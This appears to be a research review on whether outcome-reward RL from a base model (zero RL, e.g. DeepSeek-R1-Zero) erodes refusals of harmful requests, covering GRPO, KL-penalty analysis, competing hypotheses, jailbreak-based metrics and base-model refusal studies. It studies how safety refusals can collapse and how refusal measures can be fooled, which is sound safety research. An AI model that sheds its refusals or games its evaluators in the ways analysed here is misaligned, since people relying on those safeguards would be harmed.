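# Harmlessness of language models trained by outcome reinforcement learning directly from a base model

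## How zero RL works and how harmlessness is measured

Zero reinforcement learning, or zero RL, trains a language model to reason. Developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, give it problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code or logic, and reinforce the responses that reach the right answer. DeepSeek brought the method to wide attention in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Several groups have since published open reproductions, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) extends the method to a model with a trillion parameters.

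Zero RL leaves out the training that teaches an ordinary chatbot to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. It uses no examples of refusals and doesn't reward harmlessness. The finished model may still refuse some requests because it learned to do so from its pretraining text, or it may be too incoherent to give much help. The question is whether rewarding correct answers makes the model refuse more often, less often or about as often as before.

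### Base models and instruct models

A base model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which R1-Zero started, has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues text, so when given a question, it may answer, but it may also add more questions or produce something like a forum thread.

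Zero RL skips the two stages that developers usually add to turn a base model into an instruct model, the kind people chat with. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, another model that has learned people's preferences scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Models normally learn to refuse requests during these stages. For example, the Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 2.15 million prompts for the supervised fine-tuning of the instruct model, and about 110,000 of them come from three safety datasets.

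The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is blurry. DeepSeek-AI used only web pages and e-books for pretraining, but found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the last part of Olmo 3's base training. The Qwen2.5 base models, which most open zero RL work uses, already follow instructions well. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the synthetic data in the models' pretraining. A current base model has therefore probably been trained on a fair amount of chatbot text, which very likely includes some refusals.

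### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

Every training question goes into the same short template, which introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant first reasons and then answers, each in its own pair of tags. DeepSeek limited the template to this structure to avoid steering the content of the reasoning. However, the template also says "The user asks a question, and the Assistant solves it," which is relevant to refusals.

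For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program scores them. The accuracy reward for a maths problem is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, a compiler runs the model's answer against test cases. A format reward, with equal weight, goes to answers that put their reasoning inside the proper tags. Neither reward depends on what the reasoning contains. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural networks as judges for these tasks because models in long training runs learn to exploit them.

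The scores then have to become a training signal. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the $G$ answers in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format, so that only accuracy separates them. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are correct, the figures become +0.58 and −1.73. On hard questions, then, GRPO mostly reinforces the rare successes, and on easy ones it mostly punishes the rare failures, a pattern that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*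 (2025) derives in general form.

Training adjusts the model to maximise this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

with

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is a question from the training set, $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer to it, and $G$ is 16. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer with those weights. The model $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$ is the slightly earlier version that generated the 16 answers, so $\rho_i$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled answers. The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$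 and $1+\varepsilon$. Together with the minimum, it removes the incentive to push an answer's probability further once $\rho_i$ has left that range in the rewarded direction.

The last term is a brake. $D_{KL}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. DeepSeek estimates the divergence for each answer as

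$$\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

which is zero when the two models agree on the answer's probability and positive otherwise.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of training. The KL penalty therefore only keeps the model close to a copy of itself at most 400 steps old, and no term in the objective keeps the finished model close to DeepSeek-V3-Base. Anyone who argues that the KL penalty makes zero RL preserve a base model's behaviour needs to account for these replacements.

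Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers in total. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 tokens after that. Both accuracy and answer length jumped at that step. On AIME 2024, a competition exam for American high-school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. Pooling several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

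GRPO makes a refusal to solve a maths problem less likely whenever another response in the group is correct, because the refusal scores zero for accuracy. A request with no correct answer would teach the model nothing even if it were in the training data, because all 16 responses would earn the same accuracy reward. *ExTra* (2026) proves that equal rewards give GRPO's reward term a gradient of zero. Any change in how the model treats harmful requests can therefore only be a side effect of what it learns from other questions.

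R1-Zero was trained without supervised examples, preference data or safety data. DeepSeek's reasoning questions consist of 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 algorithm problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek used its safety data only for the successor, DeepSeek-R1, whose training added thousands of conversational examples, a reward model built from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and 12,000 questions about harmlessness. R1 is the model most people have used, but because of this added training, its refusals are weak evidence of how R1-Zero responds to harmful requests.

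### Three open reproductions

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero but not the training data, and few groups can run experiments on a model of 671 billion parameters. Much of the research on zero RL and harm therefore has to use smaller models with open recipes.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from a partial answer, and computes the advantage from that prediction instead of the group average. Open-Reasoner-Zero also drops the format reward and the KL penalty, and samples 64 answers per question. Training remained stable, and the 32-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's own zero RL run on the same Qwen base model with a tenth of the training steps.

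To test whether zero RL works outside the Qwen family, Zeng and colleagues applied one recipe to ten base models: Llama-3.1-8B, two Mistral models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and six versions of Qwen2.5. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When they tried a penalty of −1 for answers in the wrong format, Llama's training collapsed. The prompt depended on the model. Models that follow instructions poorly got a bare question followed by "Let's think step by step", while the others got chat formatting and a line telling the model it is a helpful assistant. This complicates research on refusals because a difference between two of the models may come partly from their training prompts.

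The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, from Ettinger and colleagues, are useful because anyone can search the base model's training data. The team trained separate versions on maths, code, precise instruction-following, general chat and a mixture. Only the maths and code versions are rewarded purely for correct answers or working code. For instruction-following, a program checks whether the response meets the prompt's constraints. For general chat, which is also part of the mixture, a language model judges the quality of the response. Their version of GRPO has no KL penalty, does not divide by the standard deviation, and discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward. As a control, they trained the base model on random rewards, and its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell.

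| Model | Starting model | Training data | Algorithm | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671B | Maths, code, science and logic questions | GRPO | 0.001, against a reference model replaced every 400 steps |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base, mainly 7B and 32B | About 129,000 maths and reasoning problems | PPO | None |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten base models, 0.5B to 32B | About 8,000 maths problems per model | GRPO | 0.0001 up to 14B, 0.001 above |
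| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (maths) | Olmo 3 Base, 7B | 13,300 maths problems | Modified GRPO | None |

"Zero RL" runs differ considerably in length, data and how strongly they restrain the model, so a safety result for a SimpleRL-Zoo model, which was trained briefly on 8,000 school and competition problems, may not apply to R1-Zero.

### Refusals, harmful responses and gibberish

Researchers test harmlessness by sending a model a list of harmful requests and evaluating its responses. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The harmful-response rate is the share of responses that a judge, now usually another language model, marks as harmful. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, use two automatic judges. One, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, marks each response as harmful or not, and their harmfulness rate is the share marked harmful.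 The other scores each response from 0 (safest) to 4 (most harmful). Their 1,418 prompts cover hate speech, polarising topics, physical danger and a broad set of adversarial requests.

Attack success rate is the hardest of the common measures to interpret, because researchers define success differently. It is the share of attack prompts that succeed, and the attacks are often jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. When the prompts are plain requests and success means that a judge found the response harmful, the attack success rate equals the harmful-response rate. But some researchers count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which makes the rate one minus the refusal rate. Rates based on these two definitions are not comparable.

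The difference hardly matters for a polished chatbot, which nearly always either refuses or helps, but it matters a great deal for base models and zero RL models. Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's answers to maths problems grew longer with zero RL but consisted of "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish". If asked for instructions to make a pipe bomb, a model in this state might repeat the request, add half a sentence in Chinese, and then loop through a string of numbers until it hits the length limit. This response neither refuses nor explains how to make a bomb, so it should count toward neither the refusal rate nor the harmful-response rate.

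A keyword matcher records gibberish as compliance because it finds no phrases like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It can also mistake a usable recipe for a refusal if the recipe begins "I cannot stress enough that you should wear gloves". And a model that has never learned the stock phrases can refuse in words that aren't on the list. Zeng and colleagues found the same weakness when they measured self-checking in DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers. Their count of words such as "wait" and "recheck" barely changed during training, but GPT-4o, asked to read the answers, found a marked rise. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found many instances of checking that used none of the listed words. There is no reason to expect keyword matching to detect refusals more reliably in a model that hasn't learned the stock phrases.

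Incoherence also distorts before-and-after comparisons. For example, a hypothetical base model might refuse 20 out of 100 harmful requests, help with 40 and answer the other 40 with nonsense. After zero RL, it refuses 20, helps with 65 and answers 15 with nonsense. The harmful-response rate has risen by 25 points although the model refuses as often as before, because it has become better at finishing a coherent answer, which is what the training was for. The 25-point rise matters for deciding whether to release the model, but it is nearly irrelevant to how the reward affected refusals. A study has to report both rates to show that harmful responses increased while refusals stayed the same.

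Evaluators must also choose whether to judge the chain of thought or only the final answer. Zero RL models write long chains of thought, which can contain dangerous detail even when the final answer does not. Testing only the final answer therefore tends to give a lower rate of harmful responses. For R1's harmlessness reward, DeepSeek-AI assessed both the reasoning and the answer.

### Three hypotheses

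The reward might be neutral with respect to safety, an idea that Cho and colleagues state most explicitly. They treat training as a reweighting of the paths a response can take, in favour of those that lead to correct answers. If a path's chance of reaching a correct answer is statistically independent of whether it is safe, the reweighting does not change the average level of safety. Under this hypothesis, any zero RL model refuses about as often as its base model did.

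The reward might instead build a general drive to comply. Zero RL rewards only responses that attempt what the prompt asked, so a model could learn from thousands of such cases to attempt whatever comes next. Refusals should then fall for all kinds of requests, and fall further with longer training. Zeng and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained ten models only on maths, and all ten improved by between 3 and 9 percentage points on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. But following an instruction about format differs greatly from agreeing to help with a crime, and the gains were small, with the best model still scoring only 31%.

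According to the amplification hypothesis, zero RL mostly increases how often a model does things the base model already did some of the time. DeepSeek-AI lean towards this view of reasoning, arguing that the base model had read enough worked reasoning to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives an example from Olmo 3, though it covers only one maths problem. The 7B base model failed in all four attempts, but succeeded in all four when its response had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". The style of these responses was much like that of the model's RL-Zero version, which got 9 of 16 right. Zeng and colleagues interpret their own results differently. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking went from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%,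 and the trained model solved more problems than the base model even when each had up to 128 tries. They conclude that training improves the underlying ability and doesn't just change how often the model gives answers it could already produce.

If amplification holds for refusals too, the direction of change depends on the starting model. A base model trained on a lot of chatbot text might refuse more after RL, while another might become more willing to help with anything. This also makes the hypotheses hard to distinguish using a single model. A base model that almost never refuses has almost no refusals to lose, so a neutral reward and a drive to comply would both leave its refusal rate looking unchanged. Its harmful-response rate could rise under any of the three hypotheses simply because its answers become coherent. Distinguishing them requires starting models that refuse at different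 rates, including some that refuse often.

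## Theoretical arguments about what a correctness reward does to refusals

Cho and colleagues support the neutrality hypothesis with a proof that is valid but covers only the questions a model trains on. Harmful requests aren't among those questions, so what happens to refusals depends on how training on maths problems affects responses to other prompts, and the theory of that is much less settled.

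### The proof of neutrality

The proof uses a simplified picture of how a model writes. Given a prompt $x$, the model first picks a path $r$, something like a style of answer or an approach to the problem, from a finite set, and then fills in the words. Each path has a fixed chance $g_x(r)$ of producing a correct answer and a fixed chance $s_x(r)$ of producing a safe one. Training can change how often the model picks each path, but not these two probabilities.

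Let $p_{ref}(r)$ be the probability that the reference model takes path $r$, and $q(r)$ the probability that the model in training takes it. For each prompt, training maximises the success rate minus the KL penalty:

$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[g_x(r)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{ref})$$

The first term is the average success rate of paths drawn from $q$.

The best possible choice of $q$ is

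$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{ref}(r)\,w(r)}{Z}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that $F(q)$ rearranges to $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when $q$ equals $p^*$, so that is where $F$ peaks. In words, the optimal model takes the reference model's paths and multiplies the probability of each by a weight that grows with its success rate. A path that the reference model never takes stays at zero.

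The average safety of the optimal model follows directly. It is $\mathbb{E}[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where both averages run over the reference model's paths. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

$$\text{change in safety} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance is positive if more successful paths tend to be safer and negative if they tend to be more dangerous. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the optimal model is exactly as safe as the reference model. Cho and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit on the size of the change, although their proof yields an exact equality.

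For example, suppose the reference model takes two paths equally often. Path A succeeds 80% of the time and is safe 90% of the time, while path B succeeds 20% of the time and is safe 50% of the time. The reference model is therefore safe 70% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, chosen to keep the numbers readable, the weights are 2.23 and 1.22, so the optimal model takes path A 65% of the time and its safety rises to 76%. Safety would fall by the same amount if the two paths' safety rates were swapped, and would stay the same if the rates were equal.

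### The worst case

Cho and colleagues also give a bound for prompts on which independence fails. Write $\rho(r)$ for the ratio $p^*(r)/p_{ref}(r)$, which measures how much more likely a path has become. The change in safety is the reference model's average of $(\rho - 1)\,s$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Since $s$ is never more than 1, this gives

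$$|\text{change in safety}| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\rho - 1)^2\big]} = \sqrt{\chi^2(p^* \,\|\, p_{ref})}$$

The χ² divergence on the right is another measure of the distance between two distributions.

For zero RL, this distance is large. Suppose that every path is either right or wrong, that the reference model is right with probability $p$, and that training removes all the wrong paths. Right paths become $1/p$ times as likely, so the average of $\rho^2$ is $p \times 1/p^2 = 1/p$, and χ² is $1/p - 1$. R1-Zero began with an average accuracy of 15.6% on AIME. Treating that as the success rate on a single problem gives a χ² of 5.4 and a bound of about 2.3. But safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1, so the bound excludes nothing. It is informative only if the reference model is right more than half the time before training.

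A tighter calculation doesn't help much, because the largest mathematically possible change in this example is $1 - p$, or 0.84. It occurs if every correct answer is unsafe and every wrong answer is safe, as could happen if a developer rewarded correct answers to questions about making nerve agents. Maths datasets don't contain such questions, but the reward would be just as verifiable as one for algebra. Cho and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards are the key to keeping a model safe, but their formula suggests that the choice of questions matters at least as much.

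### How little the KL penalty restrains the model

With $\beta = 0.001$, DeepSeek's setting, the probability of a path that always succeeds is multiplied by $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, relative to one that always fails. Even a one-percentage-point advantage in success rate multiplies a path's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The optimal model therefore puts nearly all its probability on the most successful paths available. Cho and colleagues used the same value for their 32-billion-parameter run and a value ten times smaller for their 7-billion-parameter run.

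GRPO makes the weighting even steeper. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives the optimum for GRPO's normalised advantages without clipping. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the exponent from $1/\beta$ to $1/(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)})$, where $p$ is the model's current success rate on the question. The square root is at most 0.5, so the exponent at least doubles.

Real models don't get this far. R1-Zero was still wrong on more than a fifth of its AIME attempts when training ended. Such a model stays near its starting point mostly because the updates are small and the run stops, and Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early. There is also a good reason not to rely on a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that this penalty has to be weak for the model to improve substantially, because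 a strong one also ties it to the base model's mistakes.

Replacing the reference model weakens the restraint further. Each replacement starts a new stage that multiplies the weights by $e^{g/\beta}$ again, so the total weight after $i$ stages is $e^{i g/\beta}$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/i$ against the original reference model, provided that every stage converges. R1-Zero's run had 26 stages, so its nominal penalty of 0.001 would correspond to a penalty of about 0.00004 against DeepSeek-V3-Base. The exact figure is unreliable because the stages were probably too short to converge.

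Developers replace the reference model for this reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can dominate the objective late in training and shrink the updates, and that resetting the reference lets learning continue. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that resets can take a model to the optimum while preserving the base model's coverage, meaning the correct answers it could already give. That is reassuring for maths, but it doesn't extend to refusals of harmful requests, because the reward defines no correct answer for those requests.

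### Prompts inside and outside the training set

The main gap in the neutrality argument is that the proof finds the best response distribution separately for each training prompt. Nearly every response to a maths problem is safe, whether it is right, wrong or a refusal. The theorem holds on these prompts only because safety is almost constant across responses, so its covariance with anything is close to zero.

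The training objective doesn't cover harmful requests, because the training program computes both the reward and the KL penalty only on responses to training questions. A model can therefore get the same score whether it refuses every harmful request or answers every one.

Cho and colleagues suggest that independence will hold if the reward is zero outside the target tasks. If every response to a harmful request earned zero, all the weights would equal 1, and the optimal model would match the reference model on those requests. But this requires harmful requests in the training set, where the KL penalty can act on them. With a fixed reference model, adding harmful requests with a constant reward of zero would weakly anchor the model to its original refusals. Zero RL leaves these requests out, so it has no such anchor.

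Zero RL on maths problems can change a model's refusals because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. If a model instead stored its behaviour on each prompt separately, like a lookup table, training it on 8,000 maths problems would change its responses to those problems and no others. Its refusals of harmful requests would stay the same, but it would get no better at new maths problems either. Shared parameters make zero RL worthwhile because they let it improve answers to new problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a small Qwen model trained with GRPO on school maths problems went from 21% to 37.5% on 1,319 test problems that were not in its training data.

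Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives how one training step affects the next token on any prompt $x$, whether or not the prompt is in the training set. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x) \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat r_i \sum_{l} T_x\, K(x, c_{i,l})\, d_{i,l}\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of training prompts, and $\hat r_i$ is the reward for a response to prompt $i$, minus the KL penalty. The context $c_{i,l}$ is that prompt plus the response up to token $l$. The vector $d_{i,l}$ points towards the token the model wrote and away from the alternatives, and $T_x$ keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The important factor is $K$, which measures how similarly the network processes the two contexts. Training on one context has no effect on the other if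 $K$ is zero, but if $K$ is large, a rewarded token becomes more likely in both.

Tomihari splits $K$ into two parts, one of which depends on how much the network's final internal features overlap. The average cosine similarity between the features of different texts was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means they point in the same direction. As long as no overlap is negative, this part raises a rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the context. A word rewarded in an algebra solution would then also get a small push in a reply about explosives.

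The other part of $K$ depends on the details of both contexts and can strengthen or cancel that push. Tomihari argues that useful learning relies on this part, because the overlap part is too crude to tell contexts apart. The values of both parts are unknown for a maths problem paired with a harmful request, so the formula shows how refusals could change but not whether they do. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a similar formula for supervised training and applies it to the first token, which largely determines whether the response is safe.

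### How far the effects might spread

The best evidence that the effects on other prompts are small comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which proves that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model closest in KL divergence to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. That model can still be far from the starting model. If the starting model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, the divergence on that question is $\log(1/0.156)$, or about 1.86, compared with 0.11 for a model that was already right 90% of the time.

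Their experiments are more relevant here than the theorem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths questions from the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset, using GRPO with a binary reward and no KL penalty. As its maths accuracy rose, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, truthfulness, coding and instruction following barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts lowered these scores much more. Across their language model runs, the KL divergence on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

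This is evidence for neutrality, but none of the six benchmarks measures refusals, and the starting model was an instruct model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation is 0.52, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and in some cases a larger divergence did not mean more forgetting.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect refusals to be more fragile than general knowledge. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model starts out with exactly the desired behaviour, its loss of a safety skill equals the KL divergence measured on the prompts that test that skill. A small divergence on maths problems doesn't guarantee a small one on those prompts.

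Springer and colleagues argue that harmless training often damages safety because the curvature of the training objective gradually bends the path of the updates towards the directions in parameter space that safety depends on. They argue that the first updates miss these directions, which seem to be only a few in a model with billions of parameters. The distance moved along these directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. In early training the damage therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time, so a run twice as long could do 16 times the damage.

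*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, the model still had its safety-related representations, but its later layers no longer reliably turned them into a refusal. Random subsets of the harmless data did about as much damage as subsets picked for how strongly they conflicted with safety.

Both papers study models that developers had already trained to refuse. A base model picks up its refusals from scattered chatbot text, and these may not depend on a few sensitive directions in the same way. It therefore isn't clear that the fourth-power law applies to zero RL.

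### The argument for a drive to comply

The argument that a correctness reward gives models a drive to comply starts with how exams are graded. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers any grading scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Abstaining is then never the best choice, because a guess has some chance of scoring, while an abstention always gets 0, as does a refusal.

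GRPO turns this into a training signal. Take the earlier example of a maths problem with 4 correct responses out of 16, and suppose that one of the 12 failures is "I can't help with that". With the accuracy reward alone, the advantages are:

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| Wrong answer | 11 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |
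| Refusal | 1 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

Training with a correctness reward discourages refusals, but no more than it discourages wrong answers. The model learns nothing from a group of sampled responses that all receive the same reward, so this pressure arises only on problems the model sometimes solves. It does not arise on harmful requests, because they have no correct answer.

DeepSeek's format reward can penalize a refusal more than a wrong answer. If the refusal in the example lacks the required tags and every other response has them, the total rewards are 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and 0 for the refusal. The advantages are then +1.54, −0.36 and −2.25, so the refusal is discouraged about six times as strongly as a wrong answer. The format reward would penalize the refusal even on problems that nobody can solve. However, this extra penalty is for the missing tags,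 and a model can avoid it by refusing inside them.

A less obvious problem for the compliance argument is that the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Base models are unlikely to refuse algebra problems, so in most groups all 16 responses will be attempts. In these groups, the updates towards and away from attempting cancel out, and GRPO can only reinforce whatever distinguishes correct attempts from wrong ones. That might include staying on the task and finishing the answer. If zero RL does create a tendency to comply, it probably comes more from this kind of persistence than from direct punishment of refusals.

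That persistence would affect harmful requests only if the model learned a broad lesson such as "carry out whatever the prompt asks" rather than a narrow one such as "keep working on the maths". Both earn the same reward, and nothing in the training data favours either. Some features of zero RL make the broad lesson more plausible. R1-Zero saw every question inside the same template, which states that the assistant solves what the user asks, so a harmful request in that template resembles the training prompts. Giving up on a problem ("I can't solve this") also shares words with refusing a request ("I can't help with this"), and the two may share internal mechanisms. But refusing to explain bomb-making is a response to content that never appears in maths problems, so training on maths may leave that refusal unchanged. Experiments that reward abstention can test how closely giving up and refusing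 are linked.

### Which habits get amplified

The reweighting formula also supports amplification, since it multiplies the probabilities of responses the reference model could already give. With a small $\beta$, the most successful style should become almost completely dominant. *Echo Chamber* (2025) tested this by pretraining small models on known mixtures of maths datasets and then applying reinforcement learning. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the style of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the style of the TinyGSM dataset, but switched to TinyGSM's style within the first pass through the training data. In most runs, the most accurate style became dominant, as the formula predicts. But when the pretraining mixture contained twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, that dataset's style became dominant even though TinyGSM's was more accurate at the start.

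If something similar happens with refusals, they would change because the style they belong to becomes more or less common. Suppose a base model solves maths best when it writes like a chatbot. Zero RL would make that style dominant, and if the style carries over to harmful requests, the refusals found in chatbot text could come with it. A base model that solves maths best in the style of textbooks or exam keys, which contain no refusals, might refuse less under the same reward. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from earlier work on reasoning that the same training objective can produce different behaviour depending on what pretraining made available.

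Even for reasoning, reinforcement learning may do more than amplify what the base model already does. The controlled study *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that pretraining supplied only simple operations and short chains of them, which reinforcement learning then combined into strategies that the base model did not have in finished form. A zero RL model could likewise come to handle harmful requests in a way that no sample from its base model would show, for example by reasoning at length about whether to answer.

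### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses make different predictions about the refusal rate on harmful requests:

| Comparison | Neutral reward | Drive to comply | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that often refuses | No change | Refusals fall | Refusals rise or fall, depending on which style wins |
| Base model that almost never refuses | No change | Little or no change, as there is little to lose | Usually little change, but a rise is possible if a rare chatbot style wins |
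| Longer training | No trend | Refusals keep falling | Most of the change comes early, when one style takes over |
| Same reward, different pretraining data | No change in either model | Refusals fall in both | The direction can differ between the models |
| Reward that gives credit for "I don't know" | No change | Refusals fall less, or recover | Depends on whether abstaining and refusing belong to the same style |

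A rise in refusals after training on maths alone would be hard to reconcile with a drive to comply. A fall would be more ambiguous, since training could also have amplified a style that rarely refuses, or caused the kind of damage that Springer and colleagues describe, which requires no preference for compliance. Random rewards could help separate these explanations. If the reward ignores the content of the response, a refusal receives the same average reward as a correct solution, so the reward does not favour attempts. If refusals fell just as far under random rewards, the correctness reward could not be the cause.

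## How base models respond to harmful requests before any reinforcement learning

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, usually between 13% and about half in published tests, depending on the model, the requests and the wording of the prompt. Zero RL therefore often starts from a model whose refusal rate could fall, and testing only the finished model can't show how training with the reward changed that rate.

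### Refusals without fine-tuning

Base models can refuse harmful requests without fine-tuning, which researchers used to assume was necessary. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of a set of harmless ones, while the chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

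The base models refused harmless requests at a low rate, clearly below their rate for harmful ones. If they had often apologized for no reason, the two rates would have been about equal.

The prompt had to make clear that a reply was expected. Qwen's base model worked with the chat format of its fine-tuned version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense in Gemma's chat format, so the team labelled the speakers "user" and "assistant" instead, with colons. For LLaMA 1, they used only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". Its chat version, Vicuna, normally gets an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, but they left this out so that the prompt wouldn't teach the model how to behave.

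### Where the refusals come from

ChatGPT text in the training data is the most obvious possible source of these refusals. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's answers online since its release in November 2022, including its refusals. The Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models were trained after that date, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's.

LLaMA 1 shows how a base model responds without ChatGPT text in its training data, because Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT existed. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. When Kissane and colleagues artificially strengthened refusal inside the base model, it often produced what they call "incompetent refusals", replying that it did not understand the request or could not do it. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes repeats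 the instruction instead of answering, so the difference in style may reflect ability as well as the missing ChatGPT text.

Readers of the post objected that these might not be true base models. One suspected the developers had quietly added safety fine-tuning, and suggested testing Pythia, a model with public training data. Another, Lawrence Chan, pointed to the developers' technical reports. The developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, used earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining text, and mixed in instruction data. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Chan suggested that this filtering could produce refusals by itself, because removing pages that answer harmful questions leaves a higher proportion of refusals among the remaining replies.

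The authors accepted that they knew little about how Qwen and Gemma were pretrained, and added this to the post's limitations. But they considered LLaMA 1 a genuine base model, and they ran the suggested test on Pythia 12B, which refused 13% of harmful requests. Because of LLaMA 1, Chan withdrew his claim that filtering was the main explanation, though he still thought filtering and ChatGPT text could explain why newer base models refuse so fluently.

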